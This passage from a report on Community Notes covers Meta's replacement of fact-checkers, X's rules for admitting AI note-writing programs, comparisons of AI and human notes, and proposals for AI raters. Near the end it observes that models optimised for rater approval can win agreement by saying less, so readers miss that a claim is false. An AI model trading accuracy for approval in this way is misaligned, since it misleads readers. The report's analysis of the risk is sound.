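Direct dependence on fact-checkers is therefore limited, though it varies by language. Italian notes cited fact-checkers 11.2% of the time and Arabic notes 1.4%. Among non-English notes that cited a fact-checker, 30.6% linked to at least one that publishes mainly in another language. The study found 24 languages with only one certified organisation, so a single closure could leave a language with none.

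Crowds can also do well without a bridging rule. *Insights from a Comparative Study on the Variety, Velocity, Veracity, and Viability* (Zhao and Naaman, 2023) compares Cofacts, a Taiwanese volunteer project that checks messages on request, with two professional fact-checking sites. Volunteers answered new requests much faster than the professionals, with similar accuracy, and covered a different mix of topics. For repeated requests, they often drew on work professionals had already done. People rated both groups' answers about equally objective, clear and persuasive.

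Cofacts shows that volunteers can be fast when they respond to requests and don't have to wait for opposing camps to agree. It is unclear whether they would stay as fast on a platform the size of X, where many more people have a reason to interfere. The Taiwanese volunteers could also reuse professional fact-checks, so the comparison doesn't show how they would do without them.

### Meta's plan to replace fact-checkers

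Meta is now considering that arrangement. On 9 September 2026 it began testing its notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, as a step towards ending its fact-checking partnerships there. Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026) reports that fact-checking continues during the test, that the public will see no notes until it ends, and that Meta has left out Brazil, its largest market in the region. The company gave no date for the change. It said its American programme had 1.4 million contributors, up from 70,000 a year earlier, and had produced more than 50,000 notes.

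The Oversight Board had already recommended in its March opinion that Meta leave out countries with repressive governments until it can show that contributors' identities are safe. It also recommended leaving out countries in conflict and those with a history of large disinformation networks. The Board warned that bridging can fail a minority if groups that disagree about most other things share a prejudice against it.

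In its June 2026 reply, *Community Notes PAO*, Meta accepted the Board's recommendation only in part. It promised to keep the Board informed about its criteria for choosing countries and said these might include a risk matrix. The 16 countries in the test include Nicaragua, where the government has jailed critics and closed independent media, so contributors' safety is already a concern when they sign up.

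The day after the test began, the Board urged Meta not "to consider community notes a direct replacement for fact-checking", according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). One of its reasons was that notes often rely on fact-checkers' work. LatamChequea (2025), a network of 48 Latin American fact-checking organisations, had told the Board that it welcomed notes as a complement to fact-checking but not as a substitute.

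Fact-checkers have a financial interest in this argument. Stewart and colleagues cite a survey in which only 26.7% of certified organisations received no money from Meta. The Board has no such interest, but its evidence comes mostly from X, because Meta gave it only confidential summary figures. Its advice is still sound on this evidence. Notes and fact-checks reach different posts, and Meta's notes had covered very few of the claims that AFP checked on Instagram.

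The Latin American test could provide better evidence, because fact-checkers and note writers will work on the same platforms at the same time. For each post that a fact-checker labels false, Meta could see whether contributors would have approved a note and how many hours later. Mündges points out that the company has not said what result would lead it to keep fact-checkers in any of the 16 countries.

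## AI systems as note writers and raters

There are too few fact-checkers and volunteers to keep up with the number of false posts, and X has turned to software to help. In July 2025 it announced that developers could connect AI programs that write notes, and on 2 September it admitted the first one. Only human contributors rate the notes these programs propose, and the usual scoring rules determine which ones readers see. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this arrangement in June. In its design, large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, write notes alongside people, and developers use the human ratings to improve the models.

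A year later, X was publishing 86% more notes a day, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). The paper comes from X's own Community Notes team, and most of its figures cover four weeks in June 2026. The programs probably don't account for the whole increase, because X also introduced the Gaussian scorer that year.

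### How X admits a program

A developer links the program to an X account with a verified email address and phone number. X's developer documentation limits each note to 280 characters, requires a link to a source, and asks the program to classify the post as misleading or not. The program starts with practice notes that nobody rates. X then runs automatic checks on the latest 50:

1. At least 95% of the notes must have links that work.
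2. At least 98% must pass a classifier that looks for harassment and abuse.
3. A model called ClaimOpinion predicts whether raters will find each note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claim without giving an opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the weakest fifth of Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the weakest twentieth.

These checks do not test whether a note is true. A false note in neutral language with a working link could pass all three, so human raters have to catch it. Of the 65 accounts that had started the process, 32 submitted notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active.

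After admission, a quota limits how many notes a program can submit. It depends on the program's hit rate:

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes

The number of notes a program can submit each day depends on its hit rate. A program with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500, the maximum. Human writers average about 1.4% by a similar count, which would allow a program only five notes a day. Notes with fewer than ten ratings and no verdict usually don't count towards the hit rate, but a note that gets many ratings and splits the two sides lowers it, even if the note is accurate. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid the election rumours on which notes most often deadlock.

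X also controls which posts the programs can write about. It builds four feeds from posts on which users have requested a note or asked Grok something like "is this true?" Indicator cites an estimate that X users sent Grok and Perplexity, another AI tool, almost 1.4 million fact-checking requests from March to September 2025. New programs get only the smallest feed and gain access to the others by building a good record.

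| Feed | Posts per day | Median age of a post on arrival | Share of posts with a published human note that appear in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24% |
| Large | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 53% |
| XL | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70% |
| XXL | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73% |

Only the largest feed usually delivers posts before they have received half of their reposts. To use it, a program needs at least 100 more notes rated Helpful than Not Helpful in the previous 90 days.

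### AI notes against human notes

Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all Community Notes on X and 13.9% of the published ones from September 2025 to March 2026, according to an analysis of X's public data in *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026). Purnell wrote it for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation.

| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
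| Notes written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Published | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Published, politics | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Published, war and conflict | 13.2% | 7.1% |
| Published, celebrities and entertainment | 22.2% | 11.2% |
| Helpful, among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Median time from note to verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Ratings used per published note | 304 | 908 |

The first gap is smaller than it looks. In about 18% of the human notes, the writer judged the post *not* misleading, so the note could never appear. Without these notes, the human rate would be about 10.9%. No AI account wrote one. Purnell believes the interface doesn't allow it, but X's documentation lists "not misleading" as a valid classification, so developers may be avoiding notes that can't appear. The AI accounts also chose from posts that users had already questioned, whereas people can write about any post.

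Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, avoided much of this problem by comparing notes on the same posts. From November 2025 to January 2026, their program wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on those posts. X published 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones, the reverse of Purnell's result. But where a post had both kinds, people had usually written first, and human notes collected a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes. The scoring formula holds back notes with few ratings.

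Li and Bakker therefore also compared individual ratings, scored from 0 to 1. Raters near the middle of the viewpoint line rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, and left-leaning raters did almost the same. Publication requires approval from both sides, but among right-leaning raters the difference was only about 0.01. When the researchers kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes scored slightly higher than human notes (0.21 against 0.18), but the share that reached the threshold did not differ significantly.

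The programs' advantage was larger on health and conspiracy theories, for which there are good sources, and close to zero on AI-generated content. Performance also depends heavily on the developer. An earlier analysis in Columbia Journalism Review found that raters judged AI and human notes helpful about equally often, but that results varied between programs. For the two weakest accounts in Purnell's data, only 32% and 46% of the notes that reached a verdict were rated Helpful.

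All three comparisons measure approval rather than accuracy. Miller et al. cite a finding that 97% of the notes examined were entirely accurate, but it comes from the 2024 study of COVID-19 vaccine notes, which was published before the programs existed.

### X's own writer

The largest AI writer belongs to X. Its Community Writer works through the posts in each feed in stages, and in June 2026 the largest feed produced these numbers:

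1. The feed delivered 682,889 posts. A model that predicts which posts will get a published note kept 116,649 of them.
2. Two versions of Grok researched those posts and drafted notes on 76,787. They can decline if a post needs no note or they find no good source.
3. Other models rejected most drafts. One, for example, compares a picture in the post with the picture in the cited source.
4. The program submitted notes on 8,981 posts, and 946 of those posts got a published note.

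After submission, another model checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

Across all feeds, the program submitted about 40,000 notes in the four weeks and X published about 3,600, or 9%. That is half the rate Purnell found for AI notes in the preceding months, when all AI accounts together wrote at most 8,109 notes a month. Some of the difference comes from notes still collecting ratings. As programs write more, they probably also reach posts where a note is less clearly needed.

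In June the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the published ones. Of posts with a published note, 42% had proposals only from AI and 30% only from people. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that AI and human writers complement each other. It could also mean that AI writers reach posts first and people then don't write notes on them. Purnell's data somewhat support the first reading, since people wrote about as many notes at the end of the study as at the start.

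### The demand on raters

More notes need more ratings, but the number of ratings has hardly grown. X replies that the Community Writer needs few ratings for each note it gets published. In June it received only 22% of all ratings but produced 52% of the published notes, mainly because it submits few of its drafts and deletes weak notes early. Purnell's figures of 304 and 908 ratings per published note are consistent with this.

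These figures make AI notes look more efficient partly because of the subjects they cover. A disputed human note on a famous politician can collect hundreds of ratings without being published, so a program that avoids such posts will look efficient. If a note's first few raters come mostly from the side that dislikes it, early deletion may remove it before anyone else sees it.

Many AI notes are also written for posts that don't need a note. Raters gave this reason in 50.6% of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, against 42.4% for human notes. Purnell estimates that these objections took about 6,900 hours of volunteers' time. Some notes corrected jokes. According to Purnell, Nathan Young improved his program, described in *World's First AI Community Note*, by adding a stricter filter for satire and rhetoric.

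Purnell suggests sending raters first to notes by writers with good records. He projects that 6,193 of 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings would then be published. This assumes that unrated notes are as good as rated ones. Laprevotte's analysis suggests a much lower figure, since only about a third of the notes that missed only the threshold had ratings strong enough to pass eventually. The change would also send more attention to the largest writers.

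### One company writing and hosting the notes

In May 2026 Indicator reported that eight AI contributors had written 50.3% of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of the month, and described the people behind such programs as hobbyists and researchers. Purnell wrote in June that small operators, often individuals, ran the most productive programs, although he said he couldn't identify them. He used the claim to argue against state AI laws, which he thought would burden such operators.

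DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that by the autumn X itself was running the six AI writers that dominated Community Notes. Miller's team confirms that the Community Writer uses several accounts. X therefore owns the platform, decides which AI writers to admit, sets the rule for publishing notes, and writes most of the notes that readers see. Its owner, Elon Musk, has spread false election claims.

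X's main answer is that human raters still decide which notes are shown. X also says that the Community Writer uses the same public interface as other programs, faces the same tests and quota, and is open source. Keith Coleman told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes on X shows that people value them.

This is a good answer to the worry that X could push slanted notes past its raters, but it doesn't deal with notes that nobody writes. Raters can only judge notes that exist, and a small change to X's prompts could stop its most productive writer from covering a subject. People can still write the missing notes, though more slowly. Purnell also warns that losing a few large operators would sharply reduce the number of notes.

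Outside developers don't compete on equal terms either. X's rules bar them from training foundation or frontier models on its content, while one of the Community Writer's two models is a Grok model that X trained on Community Notes data. That model can also search all public posts on X. DiResta points out that she would have to pay for such access to correct lies that other people earn money by posting.

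Her own program watches for requests for notes about US elections. Several models sort the posts, draft notes and check each other's work, and she approves each note before submission. Finding evidence proved harder than writing the notes. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and officials often explain an incident on Facebook or X, where her program may not be able to read it. In that case, it has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats the information. On election day, officials may be too busy to publish anything. Some rumours turn out to be true, so somebody with local knowledge has to investigate before any program can write a reliable note.

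Even a well-sourced note may never appear. AI programs did no better than people on the false claim about Spencer Pratt's votes. The Straits Times reported in October 2026 that NewsGuard had found notes on few of the false midterm posts it examined, months after AI programs had begun writing roughly half of the published notes. Poynter's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* publicly follows another independent program day by day. Such logs let outsiders see which posts a program skips as well as which it corrects.

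### Writing for agreement

Some developers use models to reword notes so that raters with opposing views will accept them. *Supernotes* (2024) gives a model all the proposed notes on a post, along with the reasons raters gave for their ratings, and prompts it to write one note that could replace them all and win as much agreement as possible among raters with different opinions. The note must use neutral language, cite good sources and add no new facts. A second prompt has the model judge, yes or no, whether the result follows a given principle of good fact-checking.

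Suppose one note on the Millbrook post says "the greedy utility" raised bills from $40 to $72, and another calls the post a lie and links to the tariffs. A merged note could say "The average bill rose from $40 to $72, an increase of 80%" and link to the tariffs. It keeps the facts from both notes and drops the insults. Miller's team notes that the test of Supernotes used recruited participants away from the platform, so it can't show whether X's raters, some of whom want a note to fail, would respond the same way.

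The Community Writer applies a related idea on X itself. It uses two models, one of which X trained on what raters had found helpful. Each model writes up to three versions of a note, and ClaimOpinion selects the one most likely to win approval. If the note has not earned Helpful status after one hour, and again after three, the program tries to write a better one. In June it submitted 1,363 revisions, and 78 (5.7%) became Helpful. Rewording evidently helps few of these posts, which is unsurprising because an earlier note on each had already failed to earn that status.

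X is also testing notes that people and AI write together. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, a contributor's request for a note now also prompts an AI model to draft one. Other contributors rate the draft or suggest improvements, and the text can change in response. Someone who knows where to find the Millbrook tariffs could add the link without writing a whole note. But contributors need to review each version again, because people who approved an early draft may not accept a later one. Miller and colleagues left these notes out of their evaluation.

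All these methods aim for approval, and a model can sometimes gain approval by saying less. A note on the Pratt rumour might satisfy both sides by explaining that officials update vote counts in stages, but readers would not learn from it that the claim is false. Developers could guard against this by having people check whether readers of the reworded note still reach the right conclusion.

### Models as raters

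Only people rate notes on X, but models already do much of the selection. In the largest feed, the Community Writer's models rejected 88% of its drafts before any rater saw them. Purnell proposes adding AI raters to make a first assessment of each note. Several models, trained on past ratings by people with different politics, would represent different viewpoints. The AI ratings would carry less weight than human ones, and X would label them and check them regularly for bias.

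The argument for AI raters is that they are accurate. In the test by Renault and colleagues, an older version of Grok agreed with fact-checkers about as often as another professional fact-checker would have. But a model can give accurate verdicts and still produce badly calibrated probabilities.

An operator could measure a model's calibration on claims whose truth professionals have established, and correct it with the formula that Stinson and colleagues used for people. The claims would have to be recent, because the model may have been trained on fact-checks of older ones, and the operator would have to repeat the test after every update to the model. Asking the same model five times, as the Community Writer does with some of its checks, can't replace this test, because a model that relies on a mistaken news report can give the same wrong answer each time and so appear certain.

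Copies of one model also violate the assumption of independence behind most aggregation rules. Suppose a hundred copies each rate a claim at 0.8, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. By the formula for the effective number of raters, they count as 1.1 independent raters, so the pooled probability should be about 0.82. Adding their log odds would give a probability indistinguishable from 1. Using different models helps only to a limited extent. At the error correlation that Kohli measured among models from seven developers, any number of models would count as at most 2.6 independent raters.

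Methods that estimate raters' reliability from patterns of agreement would make this worse. Copies of a model agree with one another nearly all the time, so the Dawid–Skene procedure would rate them as highly reliable and let them outvote everyone else.

Bridging may not catch errors that AI raters share. Suppose an operator tells one model to rate notes as a conservative and then as a progressive, and the model wrongly believes the rumour about Millbrook's tap water. Both versions may approve a note that repeats the rumour, and the scoring formula would count this as agreement between opponents. Real opponents are useful because each side looks for the other's mistakes, and they don't share a single source of information. Purnell's lower weight for AI ratings would not solve the problem if anyone could add more copies of the model. Capping the combined weight of all AI ratings would be safer,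 as would using them only to decide which notes people see first.

### Notes across the web and records for public figures

*Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes extending notes to the whole internet. A browser tool would show a small card with context and links beside a questionable claim on any website. AI would write the cards, and classifiers would predict whether a large consensus of readers would find a card helpful, so that it could appear before anyone had rated it. Readers' actual reactions would then be used to check the predictions.

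Forethought thinks cost is not a serious obstacle. It guesses that a post needs about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of AI output, costing $0.01 to $0.10. At that price, covering the 24,389 posts that enter X's largest feed each day would cost about $240 to $2,400. The Community Writer's repeated drafting and checking probably uses far more tokens per post, but the cost would still be small for a post with thousands of readers.

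Forethought names social obstacles. People would have to adopt the tool and trust good versions of it without also trusting distorted ones. The design has a further weakness, because its predictions would depend on where the content appears and who is likely to read it. A card on an anti-vaccine website might therefore need the approval of that site's readers, and would tend to stay hidden where it was most needed.

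The second proposal would track how reliable public figures are. Software would collect a person's past statements, take a sample and sort it into factual claims, predictions and promises. An AI model would then check the claims against primary sources, the predictions against what happened, and the promises against what the person did. Readers would see a separate score for each kind of statement, with warnings for people who have poor records. They could also inspect or adjust the method. Assessing one person might cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars.

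Separate scores avoid a weakness of a single reputation, which can hide the fact that somebody is reliable on medicine and careless about economics. Forethought acknowledges several remaining problems and suggests an answer to each:

- Vague claims are common, so the software could average its scores over the plausible meanings.
- On controversial subjects, readers could name the sources they trust, or the software could mark the question as disputed.
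- People might protect their scores by saying only dull things or deleting old statements, so the software could also record who makes interesting claims and who deletes them.
- Unreliable people would attack the ratings or sue, so the method should be open to inspection.

The answer is weakest on controversial subjects. If readers choose the sources, two people could see opposite scores for the same politician, each confirming what that person already thought. An open method would let critics find errors, but it would not settle who should choose the sources. Early prototypes exist, and Forethought expects it will be harder to get people to care enough about such records to use them.
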